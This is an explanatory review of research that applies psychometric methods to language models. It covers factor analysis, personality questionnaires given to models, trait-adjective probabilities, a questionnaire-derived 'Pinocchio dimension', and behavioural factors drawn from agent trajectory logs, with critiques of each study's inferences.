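# Latent behavioural dimensions of language models and what they reveal about personality, values and goals

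## What a latent behavioural dimension is

A latent behavioural dimension is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from many observed behaviours that rise and fall together. Suppose that language models that plan in more detail also hedge their claims more and ask more questions before starting. One hidden variable, perhaps something like caution, might explain all three habits, and each model would then have a position on it. The idea comes from psychology, where extraversion and general intelligence are familiar examples.

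Researchers who apply this idea to language models ask two questions. The first is whether they can extract such dimensions and use them to condition a model in a way that people can understand. Conditioning a model means making its output depend on a chosen position along the dimensions. The second question is whether the dimensions help explain what a model values and what it is trying to achieve. Success with conditioning would not answer the second question, because a dimension that reliably makes a model sound warmer may have nothing to do with what the model works towards.

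### Where a language model's traits could come from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It learns to do this in pre-training, from an enormous body of text by many authors. In post-training, developers use further examples and feedback to turn the model into a chatbot with a recognisable manner. Its default character is called the Assistant, but a prompt can make the model adopt other personas, such as a pirate or a hostile reviewer. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Most studies read these from the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer.

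A text predictor can develop something resembling a trait because predicting the rest of a document well requires some guess about who began it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia that has three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, without labelling the author's type, and trained a small network to predict them. A linear predictor using the network's activations at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy on new documents. When the network was started from the average activations of A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time.

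Extraction and conditioning both work in this example, but the conditions were very favourable because the hidden variable existed by construction and had only three values. The network as a whole held no coherent set of beliefs. It could act like an A-type author when it was in the right hidden state, so the "trait" belonged to the author it was imitating at that moment.

### Trait words and the Big Five

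Psychologists infer conscientiousness from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. People who arrive on time, for example, also tend to keep records and finish dull tasks. Psychologists can therefore use a single trait score to summarise these habits and predict others they haven't yet checked.

Many psychologists used the dictionary to decide which habits to study. According to the lexical hypothesis, the characteristics that matter to a group of people become part of its language, and the most important ones become single words. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert selected 17,953 words that describe personality or behaviour from about 400,000, and classed 4,504 of them as traits in the strict sense. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell and Donald Fiske applied factor analysis, a statistical method explained below, to words from that shorter list. Warren Norman found five factors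 in 1963, and Lewis Goldberg's later studies built on Norman's revised word list. This work led to the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (OCEAN).

Critics object that ordinary trait words record how lay people judge one another, which may differ from how behaviour is organised. This objection is especially strong for a language model, because it learned from those words. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers built a representation of each trait separately, from contrasting behaviour. The traits were nonetheless arranged much as they are in a structure derived from millions of human ratings, with a social axis and an intellectual axis dominant. The researchers take this as evidence that the structure is latent in language. If they are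 right, any good learner of text should develop human-like trait axes, and finding them in a model reveals little about how the model itself behaves.

An older disagreement is about whether a trait summarises behaviour or causes it. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, follow a tradition in which a trait summarises the acts that a person repeatedly performs. On that view, calling a model cautious describes its behaviour without explaining it. A stronger view is that caution causes the model to hedge. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the usual statistical practice commits its users to the view that latent variables are real, because an estimate of someone's position can be wrong only if that person has a true position.

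Behaviours can correlate without a hidden cause, however. *Psychometric Network Model Recovery* (2025) describes an alternative in which a trait is a system of behaviours that directly influence one another. For example, detailed planning might reveal difficulties that lead a model to hedge, even if it has no underlying trait of caution.

### The factor model and the principal component

Factor analysis turns the idea of a common cause into equations. In the simplest version, with one factor, every measure has the form

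x = λf + e

where x is the observed score, f is the hidden factor, λ is the loading (how strongly this measure depends on the factor) and e is noise peculiar to the measure. Standardise everything so that x and f have mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that the noise terms are unrelated to the factor and to each other. Let planning have a loading of 0.8 and hedging a loading of 0.7. The factor is then the only thing the two measures share, and their correlation should be

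0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

The factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in planning and 0.7² = 49% of the variance in hedging, and noise accounts for the rest. Among models with the same value of f, planning and hedging should not correlate. Psychometricians call this local independence, and it is the sense in which the factor explains the correlation.

In practice the analyst has only the correlations and must infer the loadings from them. Two measures are too few, because a correlation of 0.56 could also come from loadings of 1.0 and 0.56, or many other pairs. If a third measure, question-asking, has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate at 0.40 with planning and 0.35 with hedging. The analyst can then recover the planning loading from the three correlations: 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. With four or more measures, the correlations can be inconsistent with the one-factor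 model, so fitting it becomes a real test.

For many measures and several uncorrelated factors, Zhao and colleagues write the model as R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where R is the table of correlations, Λ is the table of loadings, and Ψ holds the variance unique to each measure. With several factors, an analyst can rotate the axes without changing the fit. Zhao and colleagues choose a rotation that pushes loadings towards large or negligible values, which makes the factors easier to name. The names therefore depend partly on the choice of rotation, which the data do not determine.

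Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis, but it finds the weighted sum of the measures that varies most, then the next such sum at right angles to it, and so on. For two standardised measures that correlate at 0.56, the leading component weights them equally and captures (1 + 0.56) / 2 = 78% of the total variance. The equal weights don't reflect the measures' unequal factor loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, and the sum includes the noise in each measure. Two uncorrelated measures still have principal components, although a factor analyst would conclude that they share no factor.

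Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, uses the Big Five to show why this matters. Personality researchers extracted five principal components from large sets of test scores, then described them as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. But a component is computed from the test scores, so it can't cause them, just as the total of a bill can't cause the items on it. In 1996, Robert McCrae and colleagues tested the five-factor model with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks a factor structure fixed in advance. The model fitted poorly, even on tests designed around the five components. McCrae and colleagues blamed the method, while Borsboom blames the interpretation of the components. On the narrow question of inference, Borsboom seems right, because even an excellent description of people doesn't show that the components are causes. A good fit wouldn't prove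 it either, since different factor models can predict exactly the same correlations. The same caution applies to a principal component of a language model's activations.

### Differences among models and differences within one

*Person, Population, Mechanism* uses typing to show that a correlation can be negative across people and positive within each person. Faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more errors when rushing.

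In language models too, two behaviours can be related one way across models and another way across a single model's conversations. Each conversation's score on a behaviour is the model's average plus a deviation from that average. The covariance of two behaviours over all conversations is therefore the covariance of the model averages plus the average covariance of the deviations within each model, and neither part constrains the other. For example, a stronger model might reach correct answers in fewer words than a weaker one, while both lose accuracy when a user demands brevity. Pooling all the conversations would combine these two patterns into a result that might describe neither.

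Even the number of dimensions can differ between a description of how people differ from each other and a description of how each person changes over time. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations of populations whose members each varied over time along two, three or four dimensions. A one-factor model fitted the differences between members adequately. The paper also cites repeated measurements of extraversion and neuroticism in real people, where the two dimensions that described differences between individuals did not describe how those individuals changed.

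Borsboom and colleagues press the point with Einstein taking an intelligence test. He sees the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, tries out some rules, recalls Fibonacci and writes 13. Perception, memory and insight all play a part in producing the answer, but general intelligence appears nowhere as a step, because it is a variable for comparing Einstein with other people. They sort constructs accordingly:

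- A *locally homogeneous* construct has the same structure within each individual as between individuals. Mood and arousal are candidates.
- A *locally heterogeneous* construct has a clear structure between individuals but different structures inside different individuals.
- A *locally irrelevant* construct separates individuals and does no work inside any of them, as one would expect of a perfectly stable trait.

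They complain that psychologists mostly cannot say which kind they are studying. To check whether a measurement model holds for one person, psychologists would have to give that person the same item repeatedly and erase their memory of it each time. This is routine with a language model, because in a new conversation the same weights process the same question with no trace of the earlier answer. Researchers can therefore check whether a factor found among eighty models also describes a single one. Until they do, they have no grounds for assuming that a matching direction exists in that model's activations.

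### Four tests of a dimension

A candidate dimension deserves more trust the more of these four tests it passes: it is stable, it generalises to new situations, it has a causal effect, and people can state what it means.

A behavioural measure is stable if measuring it again gives much the same result. Zhao and colleagues, who study models working as agents on multi-step tasks, test this by splitting each model's runs on a task into random halves and correlating the averages of the halves. Because each half has only half the runs, they correct the correlation r with the formula 2r / (1 + r). They keep a measure only if the corrected value is at least 0.7, which is equivalent to a raw correlation of about 0.54.

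To test generalisation, they correlate the models' scores on every pair of tasks and require an average correlation of at least 0.3. This is lenient, since a correlation of 0.3 means that scores on one task account for only 9% of the variance in scores on the other. They also require that at least a tenth of the remaining variation lie between models, so a measure can pass even if it varies mostly between runs of the same model.

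Researchers can test the causal effect of a dimension in language models in a way they cannot in human subjects. Borsboom and colleagues observe that anyone can move Einstein along the dimension of height, though not intelligence, by giving him platform shoes so that he reaches the upper shelf. Researchers can do something comparable to a model by adding a direction to its activations. They might obtain this direction, for instance, by contrasting text that shows a trait with text that does not. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the direction has causal influence, though this does not quite show that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way.

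Analysts usually name a factor after inspecting the measures with the highest loadings, but the name can imply more than those measures show. The last test is therefore whether someone who knows only the name can predict how high and low scorers will differ on behaviours that were not in the analysis. Some real dimensions may fail this test. For example, one model's sycophancy could mix approval-seeking, obedience and uncertainty in proportions that no English word describes.

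### Behaviour, intentions, values and goals

So far we have discussed only how a model behaves, but the second opening question needs more precise terms. *Behaviour* is what a model does on a given input. An *intention* is the objective it pursues in one episode, such as getting a user to call an ambulance. More lasting drives, values and priorities may lie behind an intention. *Drives* are stable dispositions towards certain actions or outcomes. *Values* are the standards by which some outcomes count as better than others. *Priorities* determine which drives or values give way when they conflict. A *goal* is an outcome that a system works to bring about, adapting its approach when circumstances change. It may last for one episode or recur across many.

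In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) define traits by input and output alone. On their view, this captures all that matters without looking inside the model. A trait measure is any function that takes a set of prompts and responses and returns a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers. A trait is a particular score, and a character is a collection of such scores. Since a model that answers at random could get any score by luck, they also require the score to stay close to the same value over repeated samples of prompts, as measured by the mean squared deviation.

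Ward and colleagues define intention similarly. A model intended an outcome if it meaningfully changes its response once the prompt guarantees that the outcome will happen anyway. Suppose a user reports a heart attack and the model says to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, and the model now recommends aspirin, then it intended for an ambulance to come. They built multiple-choice questions on this pattern and found that the largest models they tested, including GPT-4, scored almost perfectly for helpful and harmless intentions.

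The definition is clear, and it somewhat limits loose claims about what models "want". It is also easy to satisfy. A system that had only learned to avoid redundant advice would pass the ambulance test with no concern for the patient, and more generally the same behaviour can fit several goals. Ward and colleagues accept that their conclusions depend on the behavioural definition they chose, and that multiple-choice questions, many of them written by GPT-4 itself, give a narrow view.

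Their framework is more useful for judging whether a trait lasts. They call a trait *stationary* if the distribution of scores stays the same from one stretch of a conversation to the next, and *reflective* if the model's expected score follows the scores in the earlier stretch. Filling the earlier conversation with harmful answers made little difference to GPT-4's harmfulness, so that trait was approximately stationary. Its truthfulness was reflective over longer conversations, and it gave more untruthful answers after many untruthful examples. A score taken from fresh prompts may therefore be accurate early in a conversation but inaccurate by the fortieth turn, so it is poor evidence that a model holds honesty as a lasting value.

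## Dimensions found in questionnaire answers and word probabilities

One way to look for latent dimensions in a language model is to give it a personality test written for people. These tests consist of short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party". The respondent rates each item, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them lowers the trait score. For example, "I am introverted" is reverse-keyed for extraversion, so the scorer changes a rating of s to 6 − s. The score for a trait is usually the average over its items.

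### How a model takes a personality test

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues describe an early and thorough procedure for giving questionnaires to language models. They put an item and its rating scale in a prompt, then computed the probability the model assigned to each permitted answer ("1", "2" and so on) as a continuation. They took the most probable answer as the response, rather than asking the model to write one. Each item had its own prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

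One fixed prompt yields only one set of answers, which is not enough to compute correlations, so the researchers varied the prompt. They combined 50 short self-descriptions (one describes someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter) with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the rating scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents for each of 18 models. Each respondent took a 300-item Big Five test, a 44-item Big Five test, and eleven scales measuring related traits such as aggression and creativity.

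To check whether the items for a trait hang together, they used Cronbach's alpha, among other measures:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i, and σ² is the variance of the total score. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and α is 0. α approaches 1 as the items rise and fall together. PaLM 62B, which was only pre-trained, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67 on the longer test. Flan-PaLM 540B, a larger model that Google had also trained to follow instructions, reached at least 0.95 on every trait. Its scores for the same trait on the two tests correlated at 0.90 on average, as did GPT-4o's. The correlations for pre-trained Llama 2 models were close to zero. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping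 personality traits*.

These are good figures by the standards of human testing, but a long test can have a high alpha even when its items are weakly correlated. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r, alpha equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The longer test has 60 items per trait, so an average correlation of 0.1 would give 6 / 6.9 = 0.87. Using alpha also means assuming that one factor lies behind the items. The 1,250 respondents were all one model in different roles, so the correlations describe variation within a model.

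The instruction-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral had raised average scores on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and low average scores on neuroticism. Psychologists call this pattern socially desirable responding because the answers make the respondent look good.

### When the human factors fail to appear

A test score means the same thing in two groups only if the test has measurement invariance. This requires respondents with the same level of a trait to be equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues argue in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) that human personality tests fail this condition for language models.

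Their simplest evidence comes from reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of a trait. They flipped the scores on these items so that a higher score always meant more of the trait, then subtracted each respondent's average on them from the average on the other items. A consistent respondent should get about 0, and a program that always answered 5 would get 5 − 1 = 4. In a sample of about a million people, the average was close to 0. GPT-4 got 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got 1.5, because they often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

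Sühr and colleagues then gave the three models 100 invented personas and a 60-item Big Five test. In human data, the items for each trait load on their own component, and reverse-keyed items load with the opposite sign. None of the models reproduced this pattern. In a confirmatory analysis with three narrower sub-scales per trait, the fit index was 0.90 for the human data and at most 0.55 for GPT-4; the usual standard is 0.95. In one setting, Llama 2 had an alpha of 0.94 but the one-factor model's fit was only 0.49, so the high alpha was not evidence of a trait.

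*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) used no personas. It compared about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, sampled at varying levels of randomness, with answers from 365 people. One test covered six personality traits and another covered dark traits such as sadism. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis of its answers impossible. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one factor on the six-trait test consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, regardless of the trait they were meant to measure.

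GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores correlated at +0.40 with its scores for honesty and humility, whereas in people the correlation was −0.33. Average scores alone would not reveal this difference. Peereboom and colleagues warn that researchers who interpret such averages may be studying "cognitive phantoms", traits that the model doesn't have and that are produced by the scoring.

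The objection is a good reason not to read a model's extraversion score as if it were a person's, but it is weaker evidence that models have no latent dimensions at all. Peereboom and colleagues got all their variation from repeated sampling, which is more like one person taking a test 400 times than 400 people taking it once. Borsboom and colleagues used the example of Einstein to show that a structure that describes differences between individuals need not exist inside any of them. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population. Neither study had enough models to find out how models differ.

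Sühr and colleagues suggest that researchers could define new personality constructs for language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of the evidence on validity, finds that factor models of human personality fit language models' answers poorly but that measures designed for language models show more promise. Researchers can therefore drop the human factors and study whatever structure the answers have, although *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that answers may still not reliably show how a model behaves.

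### Dimensions from the probabilities of trait words

Researchers can avoid imposing a questionnaire's structure by returning to the trait words from which psychologists derived the Big Five. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, starting with 208 personal stories written by GPT-4. They gave each story to another model, such as Llama-3.1-70B, followed by a question asking for one adjective to describe the story's author. They then computed the log-probability of each of 100 trait adjectives as the answer, adding the tokens' log-probabilities when an adjective had several tokens.

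This gives a matrix with a row for each story and a column for each adjective. Some adjectives are simply rarer than others: "introverted" had an average log-probability of −5.7, or about 1 in 300, and "unenvious" had −20.0, or about 2 in a billion. Suh and colleagues removed this difference by centring the matrix, so that an entry shows whether a word suits this author better than it suits the others. They then applied singular value decomposition, which writes the centred matrix as

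X = UΣVᵀ

where U holds each story's position on the new dimensions, V holds each adjective's loading, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strong each dimension is. With centred columns, this is principal component analysis by another route. The squares of the five largest singular values made up 74.3% of the total, so five dimensions captured about three quarters of the variance.

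Suh and colleagues match these dimensions to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness, in that order. The match is good for agreeableness, where "kind", "helpful" and "generous" had the highest loadings and "rude" the lowest, but looser for the other traits. "Energetic" and "quiet" are at opposite ends of the extraversion dimension, but "careless" has the highest loading. Only four of the twenty most extreme adjectives on the openness dimension describe openness. Even so, whether a story's position on a dimension was positive or negative predicted its author's intended trait with 79% accuracy on average for Llama-3.1-70B. Asking GPT-4 directly gave 70%, and a classifier trained on labelled stories gave 87%.

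The prompts for the stories told GPT-4 to play a character who was either high or low on each of the Big Five traits, in all 32 combinations. The hidden variables were therefore built in, as in Andreas's invented encyclopedia, so "rediscovering" overstates the result. The experiment does show that a second model can recover the traits from the text and express them in ordinary trait words.

The dimensions also describe the personality of each story's author, as judged by the model reading it. Every row is a different story and Llama is always the rater, so the dimensions cannot show whether Llama itself is extraverted. Raters with different personalities could describe the same authors in much the same terms. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and had the models fill in nine other scales as each person. The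 scales correlated with one another much as they do in human data. These results show that models have learned how human traits go together, as the trait geometry inside Qwen also suggests, but not that the models have those traits.

In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) applied the dictionary method to values, using a procedure called ValueLex. They asked more than 30 models, under various sampling settings, to name the values behind their responses, and reduced the 43,884 words they collected to 197 distinct value terms. They used factor analysis to find which words occurred together, then clustered words with similar meanings. This produced three groups, which GPT-4 named Competence, Character and Integrity. Models that had only been pre-trained used a more varied vocabulary of 564 terms, including "family" and "happiness", and their four groups resembled a standard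 theory of human values. Post-training thus seems to have replaced a broadly human list of values with something like a professional code. But the study's 525 "respondents" were the same few dozen models under different settings, and clustering by meaning would put "fairness" near "justice" however the models used them.

### One component across fifty models

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, made the models themselves the respondents. They gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-Pro. The questionnaires cover personality, emotion regulation, thinking style, values, relationships, mental illness and well-being. Each request contained a single item, and the model had to reply with a whole number. The researchers used three framings:

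- *Neutral*: the prompt introduces a psychometric questionnaire and leaves open who is answering.
- *Human simulation*: the model must answer as a typical human would, and not as an AI.
- *LLM analog*: the model must answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning corresponds to the human experience in the item.

The main analysis uses the neutral answers. Plisiecki and colleagues first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, using the leading factor or component of its items. They then standardised the scores and ran a principal component analysis across 50 models and 45 questionnaires. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0%, and the third 6.8%. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for as much variance as about 21 questionnaires. Its correlations with the scores for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty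 in regulating emotions were all 0.93 or higher in absolute value.

However, the first step discards much of the variation in the answers. The Big Five questionnaire measures five traits but contributes a single score, and the component behind that score explained only 30.4% of the variance in the questionnaire's items. The 47.1% figure is a share of the variance in these summary scores, and the corresponding share of the variance in the raw answers could be much lower. The first step may also have removed smaller dimensions on which models differ.

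Plisiecki and colleagues call the leading component the "Pinocchio dimension". GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4, from the same developer, scored 1.42. The gap is roughly two and a half times the standard deviation across the 50 models, which is about 4.6 (the square root of 21). Someone who compared the two on empathy, mindfulness and emotional difficulties might report three differences in character, but a single difference in how they answer questionnaires could account for most of each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were even further apart, at 5.52 and −7.54.

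### What the Pinocchio dimension measures

The researchers first correlated the answers to each item with the models' scores on the component, then tried to predict these correlations from the meanings of the words in the items. Items with words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as "dizziness" and "grief", tended to have positive correlations. This suggested that high-scoring models are more likely to attribute experiences to themselves. But word meanings accounted for only 6.9% of the variation in the correlations.

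The human-simulation framing offered another test. For each item, Plisiecki and colleagues divided the variance of the models' neutral answers by the variance of their answers when simulating a human:

variance ratio = Var(neutral) / Var(human simulation)

Models may disagree about hearing an inner voice while reading because some claim to have one and others deny it. When they all answer for a typical person, that reason for disagreement disappears, so the variance of these answers shrinks and the ratio rises above 1. The ratio was 12.9 for one such item. The researchers then scored each model by averaging its neutral answers, giving more weight to items with high ratios. These scores correlated at 0.864 with the Pinocchio dimension.

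The correlation is inflated because both scores use the same neutral answers. The high ratios could also have a simpler explanation. Models probably share a picture of the typical human, so simulating one should reduce their disagreement on almost any item, and the typical variance did fall by 61%. Plisiecki and colleagues reply that a uniform reduction would raise all the ratios equally. Instead, items with higher ratios tended to lose more of their loading on their questionnaire's main factor. This pattern remained when items were compared within single questionnaires, but it was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.27. The items with the highest ratios also include ones about being liked, being persistent and caring about clothes, which have little to do with inner experience.

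Human ratings provided the most direct test. Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, rated 300 items on six properties:

| Property of the item | Correlation with the item's link to the component |
|---|---|
| Inner-life content | 0.23 |
| Observable behaviour | −0.23 |
| Beliefs and judgements about the world | −0.05 |
| Dependence on human circumstances | −0.03 |
| Pleasantness | −0.32 |
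| Social desirability | −0.39 |

These figures cover the 289 items with enough answers from the models. In a regression on all six properties together, only inner-life content (standardised coefficient 0.23) and social desirability (−0.41) had clear effects. On average, models at GPT-5.4-Pro's end of the dimension are less inclined to claim an inner life and more inclined to give answers that make them look good. The name "Pinocchio" fits the first tendency, but social desirability has the larger coefficient.

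Together the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in the items' links to the component. Some of the rest will be noise, and some may come from the response scales. Seven of the ten most negative correlations belong to a questionnaire on motivation, the BIS/BAS, whose standard form runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, agreement with those items would be scored as disagreement, which would obscure the relation to meaning. The ratings also could not test the rival explanation that the component reflects references to human bodies, jobs and families, because the students hardly agreed about which items depended on human circumstances. Their agreement coefficient was 0.10, where 1 is perfect.

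A model's position also depends on the framing, so it can look reticent about its inner life under one prompt and less so under another. When models answered as themselves in the LLM-analog condition, a single component still dominated, explaining 41.3% of the variance. But when the researchers recalculated the weighted average from those answers, the new ranking of the models correlated at only 0.48 with the neutral one.

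Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that post-training produces the dimension, since developers may train models both to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human. That would explain why two tendencies that seem unrelated in people occur together in models. Models from the same developer differ widely on the dimension, which makes a deliberate policy less likely. Researchers could test the post-training explanation by giving the questionnaires to versions of open models saved at successive stages of training and checking when the dimension appears.

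## Dimensions found in recorded behaviour

Personality psychologists distinguish what people report about themselves from records of what they do. Such records are scarce for people because someone has to observe the behaviour, and people may act differently when they know they are being watched. Language models that work as agents produce these records routinely. An agent works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the results. Researchers call the complete log of one run a trajectory.

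### From agent logs to features

Zhao and colleagues used these logs to look for dimensions on which models differ, without deciding in advance what the dimensions would be. They collected 345,667 trajectories released with 21 benchmarks, on tasks ranging from customer-service dialogue to software repair. They discarded runs by specially fine-tuned models, runs that were too short, and records that gave only a final result. They then kept the models that appeared in at least two of 12 task categories and sampled at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness (the program around a model that supplies its instructions and tools). This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models and 50 harnesses.

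Official and community runs of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, account for 14,296 of the trajectories, or 51%, although the researchers write that no single source dominates the sample. These runs fall into several task categories, including science, security and software engineering, so some of the agreement "across tasks" is agreement within one benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to label what the agents did in each of the 947,383 steps. The model picked out up to three short quotations per step and assigned each to one of ten groups, such as planning, reasoning, executing or reflection. The researchers turned these labels into 211 features of four types: how often each kind of behaviour occurs, which kinds occur in the same step, which kind follows which, and whether a kind comes early or late in the run. Another 107 features describe the agents' language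 and came from LIWC-22, a program that uses dictionaries to calculate the percentage of words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty. The researchers removed code, file paths and terminal output before counting.

The behaviour labels are the weakest part of the method. A person labelled 56 of the same steps as GPT-OSS-120B, and their agreement was 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower for planning (0.22) and reasoning (0.14), and GPT-OSS-120B labelled 22 steps as planning, compared with the person's 11. Averaging over many runs reduces random mislabelling, but it would not correct a tendency to label steps as planning whenever a model uses certain phrases.

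### Removing the task and the harness

A model might plan a lot because its harness told it to. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model to each feature:

y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

Here y is the feature's value in one run, μ is a baseline, α and β are the effects of the task and the harness, γ is the model's own tendency, and e is the remainder. They subtracted the estimated task and harness effects from each run and added back the average of those effects, which keeps the feature on its original scale. For example, if a harness raised the share of planning by 0.10, they would subtract 0.10 from every run in that harness. Without the γ term, the estimated effect of a harness used mostly by one model would include that model's habits.

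The correction assumes that a harness shifts all models by the same amount. If an instruction to plan affects one model much more than another, the difference remains after the correction and can look like a trait.

Each feature then had to pass the three filters that the opening section introduced.

A feature counted as stable if its values in random halves of a model's runs on a task had a correlation of at least 0.7 after the Spearman-Brown correction. This requires a raw correlation of about 0.54 (2 × 0.54 / (1 + 0.54) = 0.70). Of the 318 features, 179 were stable.

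**Consistency across tasks.** Zhao and colleagues kept a feature only if its correlation between tasks, averaged over all pairs of tasks with at least four models in common, was at least 0.3. They chose this threshold because correlations between a person's behaviour in different situations seldom exceed 0.3. The requirement left 118 features.

**Discriminability.** At least a tenth of the remaining variation had to lie between models, as measured by the intraclass correlation:

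ICC = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(within))

In the end 79 features passed: 31 describing actions and 48 describing language.

Even the features that passed the filters vary a great deal from run to run. The share of planning has an ICC of 0.24, so 76% of its variation lies between runs of the same model. One run is therefore a poor measure of how much a model plans. The average of n independent runs has a reliability of n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC), which is 0.90 for 30 runs. The filters also remove any behaviour on which models differ in only one kind of task, so the study could not find such differences.

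### Six factors

Zhao and colleagues averaged each feature for each model and ran separate factor analyses on the action and language features. They kept a factor only if it explained more variance than the corresponding factor in 95% of 500 random datasets of the same size. Two factors explained 78% of the variance in the action features, and four explained 71% of the variance in the language features.

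| Factor | What raises the score | High-scoring models | Low-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Stating the next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analysing the latest result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B, MiniMax M2.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini |
| Talkative | Full sentences with articles, pronouns and auxiliary verbs | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models, DeepSeek V2.5 | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
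| Responsible | Words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 models, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Energetic | Narrating its own checks, with words like "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1, GLM 4.6 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS-20B | No distinct group; most models are near average |

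The large percentages of variance are weak evidence of a common cause, because many of the features overlap by construction. Of the 31 action features, 20 are frequencies of planning or reasoning, or transitions into or out of them. A model that plans at nearly every step will also plan early, plan late, and plan after it evaluates something. These features would correlate even without a hidden trait, because they count many of the same events. The word categories also overlap, since each "we" is counted again as a personal pronoun and again in the total for pronouns. The factors are still useful summaries of how models differ.

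The scores may also depend on how much reasoning text each developer releases, since the analysis includes whatever reasoning appears in the logs. A model whose planning is hidden could seem unplanned, which might explain why almost every OpenAI model scores below average on the planful factor. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with open weights and readable reasoning, also scores low, at −1.28 standard deviations.

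Newer models are more planful (the correlation with release date is 0.42) and less responsible (−0.68), energetic (−0.53), talkative (−0.36) and deliberate (−0.24). Zhao and colleagues suspect that training for agent work rewards terse, planned execution over a conversational manner. Planfulness is also the only factor that correlates positively with task success (0.38), and they conclude that it "directly aids task success". The correlation doesn't establish this, because newer models probably succeed more often for many reasons and the analysis does not hold release date constant. Researchers could test the claim by making one model plan more or less and seeing whether its success rate changes.

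### Which factors last, and what word counts can mean

To test whether the factors depend on a particular kind of task, Zhao and colleagues removed each task category in turn and repeated the whole analysis. They compared old and new loadings, a and b, with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

The coefficient is 1 when two factors have the same pattern of loadings and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The planful and deliberate factors appeared every time, with coefficients of at least 0.97. The language factors were less stable. The number retained ranged from three to six, and was four in only half of the repetitions. Coefficients averaged 0.97 for the talkative and responsible factors and 0.93 for the energetic factor. The absolutist factor was the least stable. Its coefficient fell to 0.76 without the science tasks and 0.61 without software engineering, and no matching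 factor appeared when dialogue was left out.

Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the list of scores, once with a release date in its name and once without, apparently because the researchers did not merge two labels for the same model. The two entries amount to an accidental retest. They differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five of the factors, but by about three on the absolutist factor, where they score 2.38 and −0.66. A model's rank on that factor may therefore depend more on which runs entered the sample than on the model itself.

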